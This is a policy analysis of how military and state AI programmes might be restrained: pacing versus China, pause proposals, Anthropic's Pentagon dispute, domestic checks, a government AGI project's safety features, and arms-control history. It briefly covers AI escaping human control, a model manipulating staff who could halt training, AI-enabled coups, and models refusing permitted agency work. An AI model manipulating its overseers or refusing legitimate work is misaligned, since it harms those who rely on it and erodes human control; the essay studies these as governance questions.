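In his September essay, Amodei wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it gained "an extra year or two" for alignment before models reached critical capabilities. But he thought democracies could safely slow down only by as much as their lead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as saying that if they went further, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead." CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party, so the phrase can include Chinese state programmes as well as companies. Amodei compares these projects there with US companies, not with a possible American state programme.

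Amodei does consider military use when he discusses agreements with China. He wrote that any deal needs "ironclad verifiability" or must be limited enough that cheating "would not be militarily existential". In his November proposal he also asked the US government to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to stop remote access from China to data centres. According to InfoCom, he reasons that a larger lead would give American companies room to be careful.

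Trump answered the September essay by saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He wrote of the proposed slowdown that “the only one that is happy about it is China”. But China's foreign ministry also objected. Amodei had called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world, and the ministry described the calls for a slowdown as “fearmongering” from a “Cold War playbook”, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Trump objected to one country slowing down alone, while Beijing objected to the way American executives argued for a slowdown. Neither objection rules out a mutual limit or addresses what armies would do under one.

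Susan Rice, national security adviser under Barack Obama, called for a negotiated freeze with China. Both countries would stop training and releasing new models until they could ensure that AI would not escape human control. A freeze on training would also cover state programmes if the agreement made no exception for them, so her proposal comes closer than Amodei's to answering the substitution argument. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had said in January that he would probably support a pause if every company and every country joined, according to the transcript in Shapira, *Special Report*.

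Other critics worried about competition between companies, a concern that would apply even if no army used AI. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, told NPR that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the labs with the most compute and money. Four users of AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had made an illegal deal to slow development.

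### Nine times China's compute

Trump's objection assumes that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down. Parrack (2026) argues that it need not, in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, a summary of work for the research organisation Forethought. In Parrack's view, the US lead over China in compute, about 9 to 1, matters more than its lead of a few months in models. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running research below full speed while continuing to use AI everywhere else.

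A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so its research is less than 3.5 times as fast. Parrack puts the gain at about 1.9 times, close to the square root of 3.5. If the American lab used only 29% of its compute for research, it would have as much as its rival and could match its speed. At 57%, it would have twice as much and, by the same square-root rule, work about 1.4 times as fast. The rest could go to safety and security.

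The other part concerns the compute left for using AI. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China uses half of its compute for research, it has 0.5 units left to run AI in its economy and armed forces. If the United States also uses 0.5 units for research, it has 8.5 left, or 17 times as much. Parrack argues that this much compute could support several AI defenders for every AI attacker that China fields.

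The 9-to-1 ratio is uncertain because nobody has a full list of the chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the ratio at roughly 10 to 1. The dataset by Pilz and colleagues implies about 5 to 1, but covers only part of the world's capacity. ChinaTalk cites a figure of 16 to 1 from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. That figure compares the top labs rather than the two countries, and includes compute that Chinese labs rent abroad.

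Smuggling alone makes a large difference to the ratio. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That is the median estimate, and the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the ratio were 9 to 1 at the median, and everything else stayed the same, it would be about 11 to 1 at the low end and 6 to 1 at the high end.

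IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese labs recover about half of that, leaving a lead of six or seven months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If American labs gave up half their research compute, they would therefore lose about three months of their lead. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that a limit on compute would remove a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, claimed in April that the lead was only two or three months, in which case the same cut would eliminate it.

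Several things could overturn Parrack's conclusion:

- **Theft of weights.** China could gain much or all of the American lead in models overnight. Parrack accepts this, and argues that slowing down would give the labs time to improve their security. The compute lead would survive a theft, but China would be running equally good models on its own chips.
- **More chips for China.** China's own production is a distant threat, since the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. Imports and rentals could change the ratio sooner. By the end of 2027, American chips will supply about two thirds of Chinese AI compute. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China in January 2026, and Beijing told its companies to hold off.
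- **A merged Chinese programme.** The 3.5-fold advantage is between individual labs. If Beijing combined the chips of four equal labs in one state programme, that programme would have slightly more compute than the leading American lab. Washington could respond by merging its own labs, but this would replace a slowdown with a race between state programmes.

Other inputs matter less for a slowdown of a year or two. ARI's *The Weakest Link* argues that compute alone is not enough, and that China has strengths in energy, data and talent. Qian answers that cheap electricity cannot replace advanced chips, and that few researchers are moving to China. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.

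There is no agreement on how large a lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before slowing down how large it should be, and none had a clear answer. A government that always wants a larger lead will never slow down, however far ahead it is. The compute behind a national lead also belongs to companies rather than the state, so the Pentagon would need their cooperation, or compulsory powers, to use the advantage that Parrack describes.

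### Pausing alone, or on conditions

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, opposes unilateral pauses but not pauses in general. His post *Against SURA* criticises a strategy he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", under which safety-minded companies would stop, their employees would quit, and countries would restrict AI even if others continue. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi sums up the case in terms of two plans. Plan A is a global pause. Plan C covers everything else, and mostly means that the more careful companies stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe.

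Alexander prefers Plan A but thinks it will probably fail. If careful companies have stopped by the time it fails, less careful ones will lead, and Plan C will be less likely to work. He gives Plan C a better than 90% chance of success if it is executed very well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that it was wild to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

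The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that preparing for both plans is wise. He doubts that people who quit or stop harm Plan C much, and he rejects the argument that building something dangerous is acceptable because someone else would build it anyway. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C is racing in practice. He argues that its supporters want to build powerful AI quickly because they trust themselves more than their rivals, and that people who simply want to win also trust themselves more.

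Alexander considers rival countries as well as companies, but Plan C depends on careful developers keeping control of the best model. A government that took over the leading lab could decide for itself when to use the model. Alexander's first choice, quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, is a mutual pause by everyone, "including governments", which would avoid this problem. His second choice, a pause among the most safety-minded companies, would leave state programmes free to continue.

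Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander chose to attack a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving proposes that one lab stop its work on new capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and invite other labs to do the same. If they did not, the first lab would resume training. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. If it had a seven-month lead and paused for three months, it would still be four months ahead, even if its rivals had not slowed down.

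Irving's plan is for companies, and applying it to states would be harder. He points out that a conditional pause requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing, which companies rarely do. Evidence about a classified programme is even more ambiguous. A lab that watched only other labs might stay paused while an army trained its own model. If the lab instead resumed work whenever it suspected a secret programme, its pauses might always be short.

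Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would restrain AI considerably, and he wants governments at least to build the ability to do so. But he worries that countries would continue any research that an agreement could not detect. He also fears that restraint could give authoritarian regimes an advantage or concentrate power in whoever controls the permitted projects. Stopping all progress is simpler than agreeing when it is safe to continue, which might require governments to share the algorithms they most want to keep secret.

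Leahy and Alfour consider military power most explicitly. They call an American ban on new data centres "unilateral disarmament", because armed forces already use AI in war and rivals would have no reason to do the same. The ban would not prevent superintelligence either, because companies could improve their algorithms, use existing data centres, or build abroad. Leahy and Alfour instead propose an agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined, so that none has to act first.

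They object to giving up data centres and current AI systems, but they support a ban on superintelligence, even by one country alone, because a system that nobody can control also threatens the state that builds it. If they are right that nobody could control it, an army would lose nothing useful by giving up such a system. But the army would still have the chips, models and staff needed to build one, and foreign governments would have to trust that it was not trying.

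## What can restrain a state programme from inside its own country?

Civil AI laws barely restrict armies and intelligence services, but people inside a country can still limit what these bodies do with AI. A supplier can refuse to sell, a minister can issue internal rules, and a legislature can withhold money. Judges can overturn decisions, and staff can object or resign. Americans tried most of these in 2026, so the best evidence comes from the United States.

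### Anthropic's two refusals

From March 2025, Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with Claude Gov, a version of its Claude models for national security work. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts what happened next in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mostly on facts that neither side disputed.

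In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. For example, agencies can already buy commercial records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a profile of almost anyone.

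On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products an adversary might sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

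Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, while Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In California, Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Michael had claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. The company showed that it had no access to models running on military systems, and the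 government's lawyers stopped relying on the claim. Lin did accept that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He considered the company's motives irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the Pentagon may not blacklist a supplier for being "honest and upfront" about the limits it enforces, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

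The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, while other agencies may still buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had read a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" so broadly that it could apply to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because the full court had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

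### What a supplier's refusal achieves

Other companies took the work. xAI accepted the "all lawful" wording for classified networks, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The extracts OpenAI published allow all lawful purposes but bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against the intentional surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run its own safety software and keep its engineers involved, which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on the government's own rules, so it would weaken if the Pentagon relaxed them, whereas Anthropic's limits would have stayed the same.

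But Anthropic could not enforce its limits either, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and so might never have discovered a breach of contract. Training a model to refuse certain requests is a stronger safeguard, because the model can still refuse them on a classified network. In 2025 the CDC, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic helped to fix this. The clause on "minimal refusal rates" that Biddle reported, and that OpenAI says it rejected, was aimed at such refusals. The appeals court majority also cited Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon will have a legal reason to exclude a company that trains its models to refuse military tasks.

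Anthropic says its dispute with the Pentagon has cost it billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market listing to date, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, so a successful lab can afford to refuse. Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon by a few months at most, because competitors had models that were good enough. All the leading suppliers would have to refuse the same uses to restrain a state, and they could face an antitrust suit if they agreed to do so.

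### Pressure on the companies

Governments can also control companies without owning them, which is known as soft nationalisation. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the US government would probably gain control of the labs step by step, through regulation, contracts and security requirements, rather than take them over outright.

In June 2026 a single letter was enough to make Anthropic take two models off the market. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company on 12 June under the export control laws. He told it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not easily separate them from its other customers, so it suspended access for everyone.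 Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. The government and the company disagreed about the seriousness of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards.

The order had nothing to do with military use, but it affects how freely a lab can bargain over that use. A company that needs the government's goodwill to sell its best model has a strong reason not to argue over a contract. RUSI similarly argues that a lab the government has just called a security risk can hardly decline the voluntary procedure for early government access. It recommends common standards for access, so that each lab does not have to negotiate alone. It adds that Trump has favoured buying stakes in AI companies, as the government did with 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

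The Defense Production Act lets the US president make companies accept contracts for national defence and control how scarce materials and services are distributed (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). If a president used it to reserve most computing power for a government project, other developers could no longer train frontier models, even though the state had not taken over any company. People disagree about whether courts and Congress would tolerate this. It is also unclear whether the Act could force a lab to retrain a model to refuse fewer requests, because that would go beyond selling the government something the lab already makes.

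China's government has more direct means. A 2017 law obliges every organisation and citizen to support the state's intelligence work. The Communist Party has branches inside large companies, and state investors hold "golden shares", small stakes with special rights. In 2021 one such investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. A Chinese lab could hardly bring a case like Anthropic's, because the courts answer to the Party. The same powers would let Beijing stop a lab very quickly, but they give nobody outside the leadership a way to stop the army's AI programme.

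### The Pentagon's own rules

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development starts, and a similar group must approve them again before the armed forces receive them. The weapons must also pass realistic tests.

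Some weapons need no such approval, including supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the approvals when the military need is urgent. The directive was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI's contract cited the 2023 version. Hegseth could rewrite or cancel it without asking Congress, although a 2023 law requires him to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change. The directive covers only weapons, so it does not regulate how the Pentagon would train a frontier model or use one to analyse intelligence.

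President Joe Biden's national security memorandum on AI of October 2024 was broader. An accompanying framework for defence and intelligence agencies prohibited certain uses outright, among them:

- tracking people solely because they exercise constitutional rights such as free speech;
- inferring someone's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone;
- estimating civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
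- making the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- removing humans from actions critical to the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons.

For other high-impact uses, the framework required agencies to assess the risks, test the system and keep people in charge, although an agency's chief AI officer could waive these precautions.

It is unclear how much of this still applies. In January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order under which Biden had commissioned the memorandum. He told officials to review everything done under that order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy. He did not name the memorandum, so its bans did not automatically lapse, but agencies can no longer assume that the White House will enforce them. Hegseth's January 2026 memo signalled the Pentagon's approach in a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed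 Realism".

An agency that signs an "any lawful use" contract can still ban some uses internally, because the contract restricts only what the supplier may demand. But the supplier, an outsider who could have insisted on the ban, can no longer do so. The GAO found in October 2026 that the Pentagon did not always follow its own guidelines on responsible AI. Its auditors could establish this for projects they could inspect, but if an official secretly waives a rule for a classified project, perhaps only a few colleagues will ever know.

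### Congress

Congress funds the armed forces and can forbid them to spend money on a project. In 2003 it ended funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching large collections of personal data. But Congress allowed some of the work to continue for foreign intelligence in the classified part of the budget, and the magazine National Journal reported in 2006 that several of the projects had moved to the National Security Agency under new names.

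Congress also relies on the executive to tell it what is happening. One of the laws Hegseth used against Anthropic required him to consider less drastic measures first and to explain the designation to congressional committees. He sent the committees letters, but Lin found that they did not describe any less drastic measures. When the subject is classified, members cannot easily ask outside experts whether such a letter is adequate.

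Few current bills apply to the Pentagon itself. The FRONTIER Act does not, and the Sanders and Casar bill may not. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* reports that bills on frontier AI have repeatedly stalled in committee because of party divisions, disputes over state laws and fear of losing to China. A Senate bill on incident reporting would apply to the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Like California's SB 53, the Senate bill could miss incidents on classified networks.

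The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, does cover the defence department. It would turn limits like Anthropic's into law by restricting autonomous killing and the surveillance of Americans, and it would bar AI from launching nuclear weapons. It restricts only how the department uses AI, so the department could still train as powerful a model as it liked. All these bills lapse unless they pass before the new Congress meets in January. Such limits would probably have the best chance of passing if they were added to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades.

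### Courts

Anthropic's cases reached judges because the government had announced its decision and a rich company could prove that the decision harmed it. A citizen who suspects secret AI surveillance usually can't prove that it harmed them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain to intercept their messages. Even when a plaintiff has evidence, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep it out of court, which sometimes ends the case.

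Judges are also reluctant to interfere in wartime. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. A complete victory for Anthropic would protect its right to refuse such work without punishment, but the Pentagon could still give the work to someone else.

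### Staff who object

Employees sometimes know more than judges or members of Congress, and they are hard for a lab to replace. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on the Pentagon's Maven project. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. But other companies continued Maven, and Google dropped its promise in 2025. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, even though their employers were competing for the same contracts.

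Staff inside the government have less freedom. Publishing classified information is a crime, and the main whistleblower law does not cover employees of the intelligence agencies. They can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, who can pass it on to Congress. In 2019 an intelligence officer used this procedure to report Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The acting head of national intelligence at first withheld the complaint, and Congress learned of it only because the inspector general told the intelligence committees. The procedure worked in the end, but it depended on an official willing to defy his superior.

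A small, secret AI team would make it harder for insiders to raise the alarm. Few people would know enough to do so, and the government could easily work out who had. If AI systems took over much of the research, even fewer people would know enough.

### Safety features for a government AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the US government could reduce these weaknesses if it brought all American AGI development into a single government project. She takes no position on whether it should create one. She lists seven safety features, based partly on interviews with experts. Two concern other countries: a unit that follows rivals' progress and prepares for diplomacy, and research on verifying international agreements. A third would limit how far AI systems may speed up the project's own research. The other four concern what leaders learn about danger inside the project and who can stop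 the work.

Technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever the compute behind a model grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a US system that carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

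A protected dissent channel would let staff have their concerns reviewed as well as recorded. In a similar procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US nuclear power plants, three reviewers examine an employee's concern, and the employee can appeal their decision. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a representative to present the case so that the employee can stay anonymous. Contractors are currently protected if they report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. She would change the law to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up makes a catastrophe less likely.

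Hastings-Woodhouse describes a system in which any member of the technical staff could immediately halt a training run by contacting one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The longer the pause lasted, the more senior the approval it would need, and a board would decide whether to resume. A saboteur could abuse this power, so Hastings-Woodhouse also mentions a weaker version in which staff request a pause and others quickly review it. The president could also order a halt.

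The board would consist of civilian technical experts, with legal authority from Congress to approve or block the project's most dangerous steps. The developers would have to present a safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low) before training a model, after the main stage of training, before using the model internally and before giving it new permissions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Approval would require more than a simple majority of the board. A separate team would estimate the risk at each step, and auditors, possibly under a special inspector general, would check whether the safety methods worked.

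Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. This would be the hardest rule to keep, because a government that had started the project to beat China would have to stop it without knowing whether China had stopped.

The board's independence is also doubtful. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the NRC as one of her models, and in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, before his term ended. In January he had already dismissed the inspectors general of the Pentagon and more than a dozen other agencies. If a president can remove members who vote against him, a binding vote restrains him only as long as he accepts it or Congress and the courts are willing to defend the board.

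### Is state control safer?

Supporters of state control can point to the race between companies. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a single national project could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful domestic competitor would overtake it. She also cites a RAND study that found labs might be unable to protect their model weights from determined states without government help. There is a democratic argument too. Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" limiting what an elected government may do, and his objection has some force even for people who do not share his aims. Just Security also objects to relying on the restraint of company leaders, but it proposes regulating the companies by licensing large training runs and giving regulators power to pause a release, which would leave development in civilian hands.

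The main objection is that state control concentrates power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and that soldiers and officials have stopped some illegal attempts to seize power by refusing. AI that could replace those people would remove this protection, especially if only a few leaders had access to the best systems. By this argument, a request for a model that rarely refuses is worrying even if the model is given only lawful orders at the time, because it might also obey unlawful ones later. Hadshar argues in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that several projects can check one another, and that merging them would probably do more harm than good.

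Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal does not address this danger, though she says it deserves serious consideration and that a handful of powerful companies already pose it. Her safety features mainly defend against accidents and loss of control. They would do much less against leaders who fully control the system and want to misuse it.

Which side is more convincing depends partly on which of these dangers seems greater. Someone who mainly fears an accident in a commercial race has good reason to want a single careful project, although it would not end the race with other states. Someone who mainly fears that a government will misuse AI should be wary of such a project, and the events of 2026 support that caution. When Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its AI, the government tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and military contractor. The public learned of the dispute because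 Anthropic was a separate company that could speak and sue, which a team inside a classified project could not do.

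## How did earlier controls on dangerous technologies deal with military programmes?

Governments have often wanted to limit a dangerous technology while keeping it for their own armed forces. Since the 1960s they have negotiated treaties on biological, nuclear and chemical weapons and on greenhouse gases. Each time they had to decide whether the rules would cover military work and whether anyone would check compliance.

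### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. He limited the armed forces to defensive research, and a few months later extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. No treaty required this, and Nixon did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and added little to a nuclear arsenal. They also worried that American research was showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

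The army destroyed its stocks within a few years, but in 1975 a Senate committee revealed that CIA staff had disobeyed the president's order and kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It bans members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, with no exemption for armies. It allows work on germs for protective or other peaceful purposes, so a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may differ mainly in how much they produce and what it is for. The convention does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

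The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work was done at Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes and factories founded in 1973 or 1974. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of lessons from security agreements for AI governance, says Biopreparat employed over 50,000 people. Other estimates are between 30,000 and 40,000. The programme produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for intercontinental missiles.

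On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk. At least 68 people died, and the Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. In 1994 American and Russian scientists showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

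Defectors revealed the programme's full size. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described a programme ten times as large as Western intelligence had suspected. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, confirmed Pasechnik's account after moving to the United States in 1992. Alibek also said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. They were wrong, but without inspections Nixon had no way to prove his restraint to Moscow.

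Later attempts to add checks to the Biological Weapons Convention failed. Since 1987 members have been expected to report each year on their laboratories and biodefence programmes, but nobody verifies the reports. The United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001, partly to protect companies' secrets. An American ambassador also argued that the protocol would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". According to Wasil and colleagues, the convention has 187 members and a support unit with three full-time staff.

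### Nuclear weapons: inspections for most states

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two groups. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which had all exploded nuclear devices before 1967, may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

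A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure it and use seals and cameras to check that none goes missing. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. The agency sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium. The rules also apply to a state's armed forces, but the state can arrange to withdraw material from inspection for non-explosive military uses, such as submarine reactors.

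Routine nuclear inspections revealed little about sites a state did not declare, as Iraq showed. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without finding a violation. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give inspectors access to any site. They discovered a secret programme that had employed thousands of people and tried several ways to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to those the inspectors had been visiting.

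One method relied on huge electromagnets of a type used in the Manhattan Project, which Western experts considered obsolete and were not looking for. When inspectors photographed a convoy carrying the equipment in June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. That September, another team found documents about the weapons programme and refused to hand them over, so Iraq kept the team surrounded in a Baghdad car park for four days.

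The IAEA's board then confirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites, and in 1997 it approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must also declare uranium mines, certain research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit many places at 24 hours' notice, and sometimes at two hours' notice. They can also test dust wiped from surfaces, since a few particles may reveal uranium enrichment. The protocol is voluntary, but more than 140 states have brought it into force.

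Inspectors can report a violation but cannot stop it. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in Iran. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspections and sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept closer monitoring. The United States left that agreement in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran then gradually stopped complying. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites.

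The NPT leaves the five nuclear powers' arsenals uninspected, but the two largest powers agreed to inspect each other's. Under START I, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors could stay permanently outside certain of the other side's missile factories and check every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Its successor, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Great powers can therefore accept foreign inspectors at some of their most sensitive military sites if both sides get the same access, but the arrangement may not last through a serious dispute.

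The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by 1975, and today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before testing a bomb.

### Chemical weapons: military stockpiles under inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member, including the great powers. Members must declare their military stockpiles and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). According to the OPCW, inspectors stay at a destruction plant while it operates, watch the process on cameras and review the records.

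The organisation also inspects civil chemical plants, because some ingredients of nerve agents have ordinary industrial uses. If one member suspects another, it can demand a challenge inspection at 12 hours' notice, which the suspected state cannot refuse. The 41-state Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. The inspected state may conceal unrelated secrets, provided it tries to answer the inspectors' questions in other ways. No member is publicly known to have demanded such an inspection, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

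On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last declared chemical munition. By then the OPCW had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons (OPCW, 2023). This is the clearest case of states giving up large military stocks under inspection, although it took 26 years and covered only the weapons they had declared. Four countries remained outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

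Syria's case shows how much a government can leave out of a declaration. In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, killing more than 1,400 people by the US government's estimate. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility but joined the convention to avert American air strikes, as Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) recounts. The government declared 26 sites, and all the chemicals it declared were out of the country by the end of 2014.

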